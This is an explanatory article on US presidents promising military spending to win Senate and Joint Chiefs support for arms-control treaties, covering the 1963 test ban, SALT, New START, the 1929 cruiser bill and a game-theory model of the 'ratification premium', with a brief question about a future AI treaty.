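# Military spending promised to win support for arms-control treaties, and whether an AI treaty would need it

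## What a compensation deal is and why ratification invites one

An arms-control agreement limits what its parties may build, test or deploy. A U.S. president who negotiates one must then win approval for it at home, where senators and senior officers may doubt that it is safe. Since 1963 presidents have repeatedly responded to such doubts by promising money to maintain or expand weapons programs, laboratories or intelligence work that the agreement still allowed.

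A compensation deal is a promise of spending or programs that a treaty permits, made to win the support of people who could block the treaty at home. The main cases come from nuclear arms control: the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests, the two rounds of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in the 1970s (SALT I and SALT II), the comprehensive test ban that the Senate rejected in 1999, and New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear forces. A treaty restricting the most capable AI systems would face the same domestic process, and its supporters might have to promise similar spending or programs for the military and intelligence uses of AI that the treaty would still allow.

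### How an agreement wins approval

The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. If all 100 vote, the president needs 67, and 34 can block the treaty. Miller (1984) treated this rule as the key fact of treaty politics in *Politics over Promise*, an essay on the domestic obstacles to arms control. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president normally needs votes from the opposition. Formally, the Senate consents and the president ratifies, but "ratification" commonly means the whole domestic approval process.

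Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, the government can also accept limits on US arms if Congress authorizes them by legislation. A joint resolution needs a simple majority in each house and the president's signature. President Nixon took this route in 1972 for the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles, but submitted the companion treaty on missile defenses to the Senate alone. Today a simple majority may not be enough in the Senate, because senators can filibuster a joint resolution and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes.

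By either route, a few undecided senators can settle the outcome. In June 2009, after President Obama had promised to revive the comprehensive test ban, the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* described several kinds of senator who might be undecided. Some think the arguments are evenly balanced and want something to decide the matter. Some want a stronger political case for a vote they are already inclined to cast. Others think the treaty is worthwhile only if other measures offset its risks. Still others expect to lose little from the treaty and see the debate as a chance to win defense commitments in exchange for their votes. More generally, the report argued that debate often fails to change votes but bargaining often succeeds.

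The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, advise the president and testify to Congress on treaties. Few senators can judge for themselves whether a warhead will stay reliable without testing, and those who vote for a treaty can expect opponents to call the vote weak on defense. An endorsement from the Joint Chiefs helps with both problems. Miller thought military support was "probably" crucial to ratification and pointed to presidents who acted as if it were. Kennedy wanted to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 but settled for less because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs to back a full ban and believed the Senate would not approve one without their support.

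Their support has not been enough, however. In 1999 General Henry Shelton, then their chairman, testified that the Joint Chiefs backed the comprehensive test ban "with the safeguards package", a set of measures to protect the US arsenal and monitor other countries' programs. The Senate still rejected the treaty, 51 to 48. The Joint Chiefs also endorsed SALT II, which never reached a vote. According to Miller, the Joint Chiefs usually get what they want while the government is still settling its negotiating position and can then support the result, which is a reason not to read too much into their endorsements. The government may therefore win their testimony partly through the treaty's terms, by never proposing limits they would oppose.

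A president's promise of military spending is weaker than the consent he receives in return. The Senate consents to a treaty once, and the treaty then stays in force until it expires or a president withdraws from it, but Congress must fund a promised program every year. Congress generally handles defense programs in two steps, first authorizing the program and then appropriating the money. Decades can pass between the two steps. The U.S. Naval Institute (1938) listed twelve destroyers and six submarines from a 1916 program that were authorized and still lacked only an appropriation.

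A promise made to win votes for a treaty can later lapse, as one from 1963 did. Kennedy assured Senate leaders that the United States would stay ready to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere. According to the Congressional Research Service, President Ford reduced this commitment to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress barred all spending on it in 1993. By then few people wanted to resume atmospheric tests, so dropping the commitment may have been sensible. But any senator who had voted for the treaty because of that promise had no way to enforce it.

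Senators know this and have tried to make such promises firmer. In 1999, Senator Joseph Biden presented an amendment on the comprehensive test ban. He argued that President Clinton's safeguards were only statements of policy, which could not bind later presidents, and that the Senate should make them binding by writing them into its resolution of consent. Even a binding condition leaves the funding to later votes in both houses, because the Senate cannot appropriate money on its own.

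### The nuclear programs at stake

Most of the programs in these bargains were nuclear, and a few terms recur. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are land-based, and the American ones stand mainly in fixed silos that an enemy can target. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) are much harder to find. From 1970 the United States fitted missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. If accurate enough, one such missile could threaten several enemy silos, which made both sides worry about their ICBMs. Anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, the missile defenses of the period, try to shoot down incoming warheads. A state that faces such a defense has reason to build more missiles to overwhelm it. Nuclear tests differ by place and by yield, which is measured in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT.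 The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A treaty signed in 1974 capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, and the comprehensive ban of 1996 would end all nuclear tests.

### What a compensation deal is not

Four other things look like compensation deals, and writers on arms control sometimes run them together.

| Term | What it is | Main target |
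|---|---|---|
| Compensation deal | A promise of permitted spending or programs in return for support | People at home who could block the treaty |
| Safeguard | A unilateral measure to reduce the military risk of a treaty | The risk itself, such as secret tests or lost expertise |
| Bargaining chip | A weapons program that a government funds in order to trade it away | The other state |
| Exemption | A clause that leaves an activity outside a treaty or law | The activity's users, who then lose nothing |
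| Condition | A requirement that the Senate writes into its resolution of consent | The president and later presidents |

A compensation deal exists only because someone's support for the treaty depends on it, whereas a safeguard's military value, if it has any, doesn't depend on anyone's vote. An exemption costs the Treasury nothing, while a compensation deal adds a promise to pay for what the exemption allows. A condition is a legal form that can contain a spending program or something unrelated to money.

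One program can fall under several of these headings, and underground testing after 1963 is the clearest example. The treaty exempted it because the negotiators could not agree on how to monitor it. The same tests then became part of a compensation deal. The Joint Chiefs put a vigorous underground test program first among their safeguards, and Kennedy's assurance that he would carry it out helped win over the Senate's Republican leader, Everett Dirksen.

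A government cannot easily use the same weapon as both a bargaining chip abroad and compensation for senators' votes at home, because it must be willing to give up the weapon in negotiations but must also mean to keep its promise to the senators. If a president tells Moscow that a missile is negotiable and tells the Senate that it is not, the president will eventually disappoint one of them.

### Four tests of whether support was bought

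Defense spending often rises around the time of a treaty, and that alone does not establish a deal. Four tests help to separate a purchase from a coincidence:

1. Someone who could block or endanger the treaty demanded the spending before giving support.
2. The president, or an official acting for him, promised it in answer.
3. That person then moved to support the treaty, or held to a support that had been in doubt.
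4. Spending rose above the baseline, which is what the government would have spent without the deal. The difference is the increment.

Letters and testimony can settle the first two tests. The other two are harder because they depend on what would have happened without the deal. That baseline can't be observed directly, so the usual substitute is a budget plan that predates the bargaining. A deal can also meet the definition but fail some of the tests, because the definition covers only the promise and its purpose, while the tests cover whether the promise achieved anything and what it cost.

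Suppose an admiral will testify for a treaty only if the navy gets six new submarines. The president promises them and the admiral testifies, but Congress had already funded all six a year earlier. The case passes the first three tests and fails the fourth, because the president won the admiral's support without adding any spending. But the admiral may have feared that the president would cancel some of the submarines once the treaty was signed. If that fear was sound, the true baseline was fewer than six, and the promise protected money that was at risk. Applying the fourth test therefore requires judging how safe the existing funding was.

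Suppose that a senator demands $2 billion for the weapons laboratories. The president agrees, Congress adds the whole sum to earlier plans, and the senator votes no. The demand, the promise and the increment are all present, but the payment did not buy the senator's vote. It may have bought other votes if the laboratory money reassured colleagues, but anyone who claims this has to show that those colleagues were in doubt before the money and in favor after it.

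### A hard case: the cruisers of 1929

In August 1928 fifteen governments signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, a treaty renouncing war as an instrument of national policy, and many more soon joined. The US Senate considered both the pact and a warship bill that winter, approving the pact on January 15, 1929, and the ships three weeks later. The resulting law, U.S. Congress' *An Act To authorize the construction of certain naval vessels* (1929), authorized fifteen light cruisers at up to $17 million each and an aircraft carrier at up to $19 million, for a total of up to $274 million. Because the Senate approved the warships so soon after the peace treaty, the two votes look like a compensation deal.

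The best evidence for a link between the naval bill and the pact is *The Peace Pact* (1928), a wire report of August 31, 1928, in New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian. It cited unnamed officials who said President Coolidge was likely to ask the Senate to pass the naval bill before it took up the pact, for fear that debate over the pact would distract from defense needs. In December, supporters of the pact blocked a motion to take up the naval bill, and a filibuster of more than two hours followed before the factions agreed to put off both measures until January, according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive. In mid-January, *Pact Still Fended Off* (1929), in the Sun (Auckland), reported that Coolidge's advisers blamed the pact's delay on senators who wanted the cruisers in the naval bill.

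These reports show a fight over the Senate's timetable, and none of them names a senator who made a vote for the pact depend on the ships. The threat they describe came from Senator Hiram Bingham, who had reportedly gathered 20 signatures from colleagues pledged to defeat the pact unless the Senate approved a statement of how the United States understood it. Blocking a treaty in a full Senate of 96 took 33 votes, but 20 was enough to worry Coolidge, who called Bingham in for a talk of several hours.

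Senator William Borah, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, ended the deadlock by accepting a committee report stating that the pact left intact the right of self-defense and the Monroe Doctrine, the US claim to keep outside powers from interfering in the Americas. According to Papers Past's *Kellogg Treaty*, the vote came suddenly after a private agreement on this text, and Secretary of State Frank Kellogg said afterwards that the report had no effect on the treaty. The concession was thus weaker than a condition of the kind Biden later sought, and it included no money.

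The pact also probably did not need a deal to pass. A secret poll in December had reportedly found only ten votes against it. In the Coolidge Foundation's *Press Conference, December 18, 1928* (1928), the president told reporters that the pact had enough support to pass without reservations. Voteview's *70th Congress > Senate > Vote 143* records the final count as 85 to 1. These reports give no sign that the cruisers changed any senator's position. Still, some senators may have found it easier to vote for the pact because they expected the cruisers to follow, and the wire services could have missed a private assurance.

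The evidence is stronger on the baseline, meaning the spending that would have happened without the pact. The House passed the cruiser bill about a year before the Senate did, according to Papers Past's *The Naval Race*, and so months before the pact was signed. Coolidge was already defending the plan in February 1928, as something for the navy to work toward "as funds become available" (Coolidge 1928, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). In January 1929 he gave reporters a military reason for it, saying that the navy had 22 cruisers more than twenty years old and that newer ships outclassed them (transcribed in Coolidge Foundation 1929). Only the faster schedule was arguably an addition. The Senate kept a three-year limit for starting the ships, which Coolidge opposed, and passed the bill 68 to 12, as Time magazine reported. It is hard to describe that schedule as Coolidge's payment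 for the pact, because Congress imposed it against his wishes after the pact had already passed.

The 1929 bill therefore fails the second and fourth tests on this evidence, and probably the first and third as well. It better fits the description of a bargaining chip. The law let the president suspend construction if the naval powers agreed on further limits, and Senator Claude Swanson, opening the debate on the bill, presented it as a way to bring Britain and Japan to terms. In December 1929, two of the first five cruisers were under construction and the navy was holding the other three until after a naval conference in London, according to a report in Papers Past. When the U.S. Congress authorized a larger fleet in 1934, six of the fifteen cruisers were still "not yet constructed", according to the act.

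## Why presidents pay and what sets the price

Some presidents have won approval for an arms-control treaty at almost no cost, while others have had to promise billions of dollars for weapons. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) explains the difference by how far senators trust the president's judgment of the rival state. When a hawk, someone who puts a high value on military strength, calls a treaty safe, senators tend to believe him because he would not give up weapons lightly. They give a dove's word less weight because he might want to cut weapons even if the rival were likely to cheat. He needs a respected defense expert in the Senate to vouch for the treaty, and the expert can ask for a concession in return. This concession is the ratification premium, and it is usually extra defense effort in areas the treaty doesn't restrict.

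The argument revises the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. Nixon's long record as an anti-communist protected him from charges of weakness when he visited Beijing in 1972. Kreps and colleagues think that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat Nixon beat in 1968, could have gone too, but would have had to give up more at home to do it.

### The players and the order of moves

The argument takes the form of a game between three people. The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator is the one whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. The endorser is another senator, who specializes in defense and knows as much about the rival as the president does. The game has four steps:

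1. Chance determines whether the rival will keep its side of the treaty. The president and the endorser learn the answer, but the pivotal senator knows only the odds.
2. The president proposes a cut in US military effort in return for a fixed cut by the rival. The rival accepts if the US cut is large enough.
3. The endorser decides whether to back the treaty.
4. The pivotal senator sees that decision and votes. If the treaty passes, the United States makes its cuts, and the rival does so only if it was trustworthy.

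A failed treaty hurts a president politically, and senators from the other party gain from defeating him. In the model, this partisan gain has the same effect as making those senators more hawkish, so an observer can't easily tell a senator who fears the treaty from one who wants the president to fail.

Kreps and colleagues leave voters out of their game because few of them follow the details. In a Pew survey shortly before the New START vote, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. The game also leaves out the Joint Chiefs. Kreps and colleagues accept that a treaty needs the Chiefs' backing, but study only what a president pays beyond the price of that backing.

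### What happens with and without a payment

Suppose first that the president cannot offer a payment. A president who is an extreme hawk signs nothing, because even the smallest cut the rival would accept is too large for him. A president closer to the middle signs only if he expects the rival to comply, since he would not want the cuts otherwise. The pivotal senator can infer from his signature that he expects compliance, and votes yes whatever the endorser does.

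A strongly dovish president would welcome the cuts even if the rival cheated, so the pivotal senator can't learn from his signature whether the rival will comply. If the endorser is no more hawkish than she is, the endorser will back any safe treaty she would accept, and that endorsement is enough to win her vote. But defense specialists in Congress tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues. When the endorser is more hawkish than the pivotal senator, the president must choose between modest cuts, which the endorser will support and the Senate will certainly approve, and deeper cuts that may fail. The senator has to reject some of the deeper treaties, including some good ones, because if she always approved them, a dove would have reason to propose them even when he knew the rival would cheat.

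A payment lets the president make deeper cuts without this risk, because it compensates the endorser for a treaty that goes further than the endorser would like. The deeper the cuts and the more dovish the president, the larger the payment. It also grows with polarization, which moves the two parties' preferences apart and gives the president's opponents more to gain from his defeat.

In the model, an endorsement keeps its value even when everyone knows that the president bought it, because the endorser knows whether the rival will cheat and would demand more to back an unsafe treaty. The pivotal senator can see the payment, so she approves the treaty if the endorser accepted the lower amount and refuses if the president had to pay the higher one.

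Paying the endorser is also cheaper than paying the pivotal senator directly. The senator does not know whether the rival will cheat, so the president would have to offer her more than any president with an unsafe treaty would be willing to offer. But if the endorser is very hawkish or very partisan, a president may do better to propose smaller cuts or risk defeat than to pay.

### A worked example

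In their appendix, Kreps and colleagues give all three players the same formula for the value of military effort:

U = (1 − m) + g · m / (m + n)

Here m is the share of national resources that the player's country devotes to its military, n is the rival's share, and g is the weight the player puts on relative strength, which is higher for hawks. The first part is what remains for civilian use. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for, multiplied by g.

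A small increase in m costs an equal amount of civilian consumption and adds g · n / (m + n)² for each unit of effort. The player's preferred effort is the point where the cost and the benefit are equal, which is m = √(g · n) − n. To take some illustrative numbers, let the rival's effort be n = 0.25. A dove with g = 1 then prefers √0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25, and a hawk with g = 1.44 prefers √0.36 − 0.25 = 0.35. (The appendix requires g to be greater than 4n, so that nobody wants to spend more when the rival cuts. The dove here sits exactly on that limit.)

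Suppose the country currently spends 0.35, as the hawk prefers, and the rival's effort stays fixed. A cut to 0.30 leaves the hawk worse off by only 0.0045, because she is close to her preferred level, and the dove better off by 0.0121. If he pays her any amount between those two figures, both gain. With a cut to 0.25, the dove's ideal, she would lose 0.0200 and he would gain only 0.0167, so no payment could satisfy both. A payment can work because their preferences differ, but only if the dove accepts a smaller cut than he wants. The best compromise is the level that a player with the average of their two weights would prefer, which is close to 0.30.

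A treaty adds a cut by the rival. Suppose the rival promises to cut from 0.25 to 0.24 in return for a US cut from 0.35 to 0.30, and the hawk gains 0.02 if the president is defeated. If the rival complies, the treaty is worth 0.01 to her, so she needs a payment of at least 0.01 to make up the rest of the lost political gain. The president gains 0.0222, which is enough to cover that payment. If the rival cheats, she loses 0.0045 from the treaty and needs at least 0.0245, which is more than the 0.0121 the president would gain. A small payment is therefore a sign that the treaty is safe. In this example, if the rival complies and the hawk has no partisan reason to oppose the treaty, she would endorse it without any payment.

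Kreps and colleagues expect the payment to be defense spending, because an endorser who took an unrelated favor could hardly claim to judge the treaty on its military merits. But paying in defense spending makes the price a less reliable signal than it is in their model. Their proof assumes that the payment does not benefit the pivotal senator, and they concede that if it did, a president could buy her support even for an unsafe treaty. A senator who worries about defense would probably value the same submarines or laboratories as the endorser. They also assume that the treaty and the payment take effect together or not at all, but Congress has to fund the payment every year.

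Such payments can offset much of what a treaty cuts. In the model, a strong dove may even end up with more total military effort than a moderate one, despite signing a treaty with deeper cuts. The rival cannot object to this in the model, and in practice Moscow does not seem to have objected to the increases that Presidents Carter and Obama offered.

### The evidence from two pairs of treaties

Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties that limited long-range nuclear forces. SALT I and SALT II date from the Cold War, and SORT (the Moscow Treaty) and New START came after it. In each pair, a Republican president signed one treaty and a Democrat signed the other. To approximate how hawkish presidents and senators were, the researchers used a left-right scale that political scientists derive mainly from roll-call votes. They traced what each president offered, and to whom, through archives,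 interviews and news reports.

| Treaty | President | Main payment | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Nixon, Republican | Weapons programs for the Joint Chiefs, which he largely wanted anyway | 88–2 |
| SALT II (1979) | Carter, Democrat | Defense growth of about 4 percent, after he had asked for 3 | None |
| SORT (2002) | Bush, Republican | Almost nothing | 95–0 |
| New START (2010) | Obama, Democrat | About $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernization | 71–26 |

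SORT and New START make the more telling comparison because their terms were so similar. SORT limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads and New START to 1,550, but New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, so by some counts SORT cut deeper. SORT had no inspection system of its own and relied on an earlier treaty's. Senator John Kerry complained that the Senate had never considered such a flimsy treaty, but it approved SORT without amendment. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council staff, told Kreps that Bush could simply have asked legislators to trust him, but they did not trust Obama to have made the best deal he could.

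The longer record is less clear. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen US agreements with Moscow since 1963. Republicans signed nine, which all eventually won approval, though two waited more than a decade. Democrats signed six, and two failed. If the two failures were spread at random over the fifteen agreements, both would be Democratic agreements about one time in seven. Kreps and colleagues also find no significant difference in success rates. That is consistent with their theory, which predicts that doves pay more but not necessarily that they fail more often.

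### Where the evidence is weak

Four treaties are too few to separate the effect of a president's reputation from the effect of his circumstances. Both Republican presidents' treaties reached the Senate when relations with Moscow were fairly good. SALT II ran into a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba and then the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and New START followed Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia. Any president might have had to promise more military spending at such times. Kreps and colleagues reply that President Ford left Carter a nearly finished SALT II agreement, so a second treaty was not bound to run into trouble. But Ford never had to take that agreement through the Senate, so we don't know how much spending he would have had to promise.

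A simpler theory would also explain the pattern. A Democratic president needs votes from Republicans, many of whom don't like arms control, while a Republican president needs votes from Democrats, most of whom already do. On this view, the payment compensates senators who dislike the treaty, and the endorsement tells them nothing new. Some evidence suggests that senators do learn from endorsers. Senator Lawton Chiles said during the SALT II debate that most colleagues lacked the time to become experts and looked for somebody to trust. But New START passed even though Senator Jon Kyl, whom Republicans had treated as their voice on the treaty, turned against it.

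Senator Sam Nunn, the endorser whom Carter courted for SALT II, doesn't fit the model well either. He scores slightly to the left of the pivotal senator on Kreps and colleagues' scale. Under the model, an endorser in that position would back a safe treaty without asking for anything in return, but Nunn demanded a larger defense budget. The most likely explanation is that he was more hawkish on defense than his overall voting record suggests. If so, the scale measures hawkishness poorly in the case where a senator's demand is best documented.

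The size of the premium is uncertain too. Kreps and colleagues treat Nixon's payment as cheap because Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later wrote that the administration had been "determined to do anyway" what it promised the Joint Chiefs for SALT I. But part of Obama's payment may have been cheap as well, since he accepted that the nuclear arsenal needed modernizing, though he said he would have preferred to spend less. Kreps and colleagues do not estimate a budget baseline for any of the four treaties. They also leave out most of what Nixon promised, because they set aside the price of the Joint Chiefs' support, and including it would narrow the gap between hawks and doves.

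### Reagan, Gorbachev and the leader on the other side

President Reagan's peace with the Soviet Union is mixed evidence for the idea that hawks have an advantage. Reagan had built his career on anti-communism, and in 1988 the Senate approved his treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5, which seems to support the idea strongly. But as Goldfien points out in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, a 2025 article in the journal International Security, Mikhail Gorbachev was a dove who pursued dovish policies, and he contributed at least as much to ending the Cold War.

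Goldfien argues that hawks have the advantage only where leaders answer to voters. An elected leader must persuade people who know less than he does, and a hawk does this more easily. Gorbachev did not have to persuade voters, so he could pursue cooperation openly and remove hard-liners from his government. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Egypt and Israel, which Anwar Sadat, an unelected dove, made with Menachem Begin, an elected hawk. Both of his cases have this pairing and both succeeded, so they cannot show how an elected dove would have done in Reagan's place.

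If Goldfien is right, the ratification premium depends partly on who governs the rival state. When a foreign leader plainly wants an agreement, senators have a reason to think it safe apart from any endorsement, so the president needs less help from an endorser. By late 1987, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favorably as unfavorably, according to a poll Goldfien cites. Some of the Senate's enthusiasm for Reagan's treaty may therefore have been due to Gorbachev. The model cannot separate Gorbachev's influence from Reagan's because it holds the rival's offer fixed.

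### The military's leverage in Moscow

Soviet leaders did not need to persuade voters, but they depended on their officers for information. The Washington Monthly's *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* describes a session of the SALT talks at which the civilian head of the Soviet delegation confused the sizes of an American and a Soviet missile. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov corrected him, and afterwards urged an American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware so specifically, because it need not concern Ogarkov's civilian colleagues. According to a RAND paper, the Defense Ministry and the General Staff long had exclusive control of military doctrine and force requirements and, to a considerable degree, of negotiating positions.

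CNA (2024), a US defense research organization, concludes that the Russian military's influence on arms control can still vary greatly, depending on its relations with political leaders and on whether officers can monopolize information and keep civilians out. CNA advises American officials to watch the General Staff's Main Operational Directorate, the center of Russian expertise on nuclear planning, because its participation is a sign that Moscow is serious about a negotiation. In the American model the president knows as much as the endorser, but a leader in Moscow may know less than his generals, which makes it harder to tell whether they are asking for more weapons because a treaty is dangerous or just because they want them.

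Russia's parliament has also made demands of this kind. Many members refused to support START II, a 1993 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, until the government presented a plan to finance those forces through 2010. The lower house approved the treaty in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, according to FAS's *START II*. This demand resembles a ratification premium, but much of the plan may have covered forces that Russia would have kept anyway.

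## The 1963 test ban and the Joint Chiefs' four safeguards

In Washington this kind of bargaining began in the summer of 1963, when the Joint Chiefs asked for four measures to accompany a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones. President Kennedy promised all four, the Chiefs testified for the treaty, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*, a retrospective for the Arms Control Association, that Kennedy won the Chiefs' support by promising aggressive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories.

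The Joint Chiefs attached four safeguards to their support for the 1963 test ban, and Kennedy's promises to carry them out added roughly $100 million to the first year's budget. But the Chiefs' own papers suggest that the treaty's political benefits did more than the safeguards to change their minds. The treaty was probably already going to pass before Kennedy put his promises in a letter to the Senate's leaders.

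### How the Chiefs came to support the treaty

The Chiefs at first opposed a test ban. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes them as arguing in April 1963 that the United States could keep its superiority in nuclear weapons "only through an energetic test program in all environments". On July 2 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a ban that would still allow underground tests. A week later Kennedy discussed the Chiefs' opposition in a private meeting with Vice President Johnson, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library and Museum (2007), which released a tape of the meeting.

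The Chiefs put their view in writing on July 16, when American negotiators were already in Moscow. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), they set six criteria for a ban of the kind Khrushchev had proposed:

1. Giving up all tests except underground ones must not significantly weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union, which must not hold an important lead in nuclear technology when the treaty takes effect.
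2. Secret Soviet tests must not significantly weaken it either.
3. US underground testing must go on fast enough to ensure continued progress.
4. The United States must stay ready to test in the atmosphere.
5. It must treat reasonable evidence of a forbidden test as a violation, and be willing to withdraw because of it.
6. Withdrawal must be simple and quick.

The Chiefs doubted that the treaty would meet either of the first two. They called it "militarily disadvantageous" and concluded that only overriding nonmilitary considerations could put it in the national interest.

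Over the next four weeks, the Chiefs looked for the nonmilitary considerations, and the administration began to promise the testing and readiness they had asked for. Taylor asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk in a July 27 letter (Taylor 1963) how far the treaty would reduce world tension, restrain the arms race and widen the split in the Communist bloc. By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed and tested nuclear weapons, had asked its laboratories to plan for a quick return to atmospheric testing. Kennedy told a television audience on July 26 that the country would remain ready to resume all forms of testing. He repeated this on August 8 in his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy 1963) and added that the laboratories would keep up an active program that included underground tests.

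The Chiefs announced their support in *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They now had four criteria. Under the first, a Soviet lead ruled out the treaty only if it was significant and the United States could not overcome it under the treaty. The second was that successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance, and the third was that withdrawal must be uncomplicated. The fourth, which was new, required the treaty to bring "adequate compensatory advantages elsewhere" if it did not fully meet the first two. Underground testing and readiness had been criteria in July, but the Chiefs now called them a closely related matter and "not a criterion for the treaty itself".

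The Chiefs judged the treaty's possible political benefits important enough to offset the technological losses. If the treaty further divided the Soviet Union from China, they wrote, that would be a major achievement with important military benefits. They also thought that if most of the world's countries signed, the treaty should help to slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce the causes of tension. They concluded that the country could accept the treaty's risks "if adequate safeguards are established".

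### What the treaty cost and what each safeguard was for

The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the Soviet Union led in high-yield weapons, the United States led in low-yield weapons, and the two were about even in the middle range. The treaty would lock in the Soviet lead, because the largest bombs were too powerful to test underground. The Soviets could still catch up on small weapons through underground tests, though at considerable expense. The Chiefs did not think the high-yield gap was very serious, because they had never regarded the very largest weapons as important and considered the United States clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war.

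The Chiefs also worried about weapons effects, meaning what a nuclear explosion does to missiles, silos, radars and other equipment. For example, its electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics, might leave missiles stuck in their silos. Some of this knowledge could come only from explosions in the air or in space, and they suspected that the Soviets already had more of it. Without atmospheric tests, the military also could not try out complete weapons under realistic conditions. Both sides could still build missile defenses, but these would be less effective than they could have been with more atmospheric tests.

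The safeguards were meant to reduce these losses, along with the risks of cheating and sudden withdrawal.

**Underground testing.** The Chiefs asked for a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" program of underground tests to learn as much as possible of what the military would otherwise have learned from atmospheric tests. McNamara told senators that smaller underground tests could check designs for weapons of 10 megatons or more (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), but he conceded that some effects were hard or impossible to study underground. In July the Chiefs had predicted that progress would increasingly depend on testing a weapon's design and effects together in realistic conditions, and that pressure for an occasional atmospheric test would grow.

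**Laboratories.** The second safeguard called for modern laboratories and research programs that would attract and keep good scientists. The danger was that weapons scientists would leave once they had fewer experiments to prepare. Kennedy himself had said in 1962 that top scientists would not concentrate on an experiment that might never take place. Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman from California, quoted the remark back to him in a letter that he later published as *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty* (Hosmer 1963).

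**Readiness to test in the atmosphere.** Any party could leave the treaty on 90 days' notice, and the Chiefs feared that the Soviets would abandon it abruptly and then run a long series of tests. The Soviets had done something similar in September 1961, when they ended a nearly three-year pause in testing, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until the following April. The third safeguard would keep test sites, aircraft and instruments on hand so that the United States could resume testing sooner the next time.

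**Detection and intelligence.** In July the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the Soviets could probably get away with occasional tests of up to 20 kilotons at high altitude over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, or with a very large test in outer space. Better monitoring would make cheating riskier. By August the Chiefs described the possible gains from secret tests as a relatively minor factor, provided the United States maintained adequate safeguards.

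The Chiefs said their most serious reservation, which none of the four safeguards directly addressed, was that "a euphoria in the West" would make the United States and its allies less vigilant and less willing to pay for defense. They therefore wanted ratification to come with evidence of a clear intent to maintain and improve the West's military strength. New spending would provide that evidence even where its technical value was modest. This helps explain why the Chiefs wanted promises about programs the government was already running.

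### The hearings and Kennedy's letter

McNamara testified on August 13, the second day of the Senate hearings. He said that the Chiefs fully agreed with the decision to seek the treaty, according to Realtime1960s' contemporary summary, *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*. His statement was incomplete, because the Chiefs had called such a treaty militarily disadvantageous four weeks earlier.

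The following day the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, under Senator John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, asked how the administration would carry out the safeguards. The answers came on August 23 in two letters, which Congress later printed in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963). Taylor sent the Chiefs' standards for judging each measure. Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric sent the administration's commitments, which repeated those standards almost word for word, with "should" mostly changed to "will". Under the most specific standard, on readiness, the United States would aim to conduct its first atmospheric test of an existing weapon within about two months of a decision, its first test of a new design within about three, and its first test of weapons effects within about six. Taylor wrote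 that Gilpatric's plans met the Chiefs' requirements as they then foresaw them.

Senators also asked the Chiefs whether they would have backed the treaty if the government had not already committed itself. General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, said he would probably have recommended against it, but supported ratification now that the United States had signed. The other three service chiefs said they would probably have supported it anyway, according to Papers Past's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*. Time reported that one of them, General David Shoup of the Marine Corps, had read the text before the negotiators initialed it and favored going ahead.

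On August 18 the Democrat and Chronicle's *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963) reported that the treaty was heading for "overwhelming ratification". But in early September the Preparedness Subcommittee voted 6 to 1 to approve a report warning of serious military disadvantages.

On the morning of September 9, the Senate's Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, and its Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, visited Kennedy and suggested that he clarify his policy in writing. Kennedy agreed. Dirksen announced that day that he would vote for the treaty and said that Kennedy's letter would help calm other senators' fears, according to *Test-Ban Treaty* (1963), a wire report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*.

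Kennedy gave eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in his *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (Kennedy 1963), dated September 10 and released the next day. Four covered the safeguards: the government would pursue underground testing vigorously and fund it, stay ready to test in the atmosphere, improve its detection facilities and maintain strong weapons laboratories. Another promised continued work on peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. The other three concerned the president's authority to use nuclear weapons in war, the Soviet military presence in Cuba, and American refusal to recognize East Germany.

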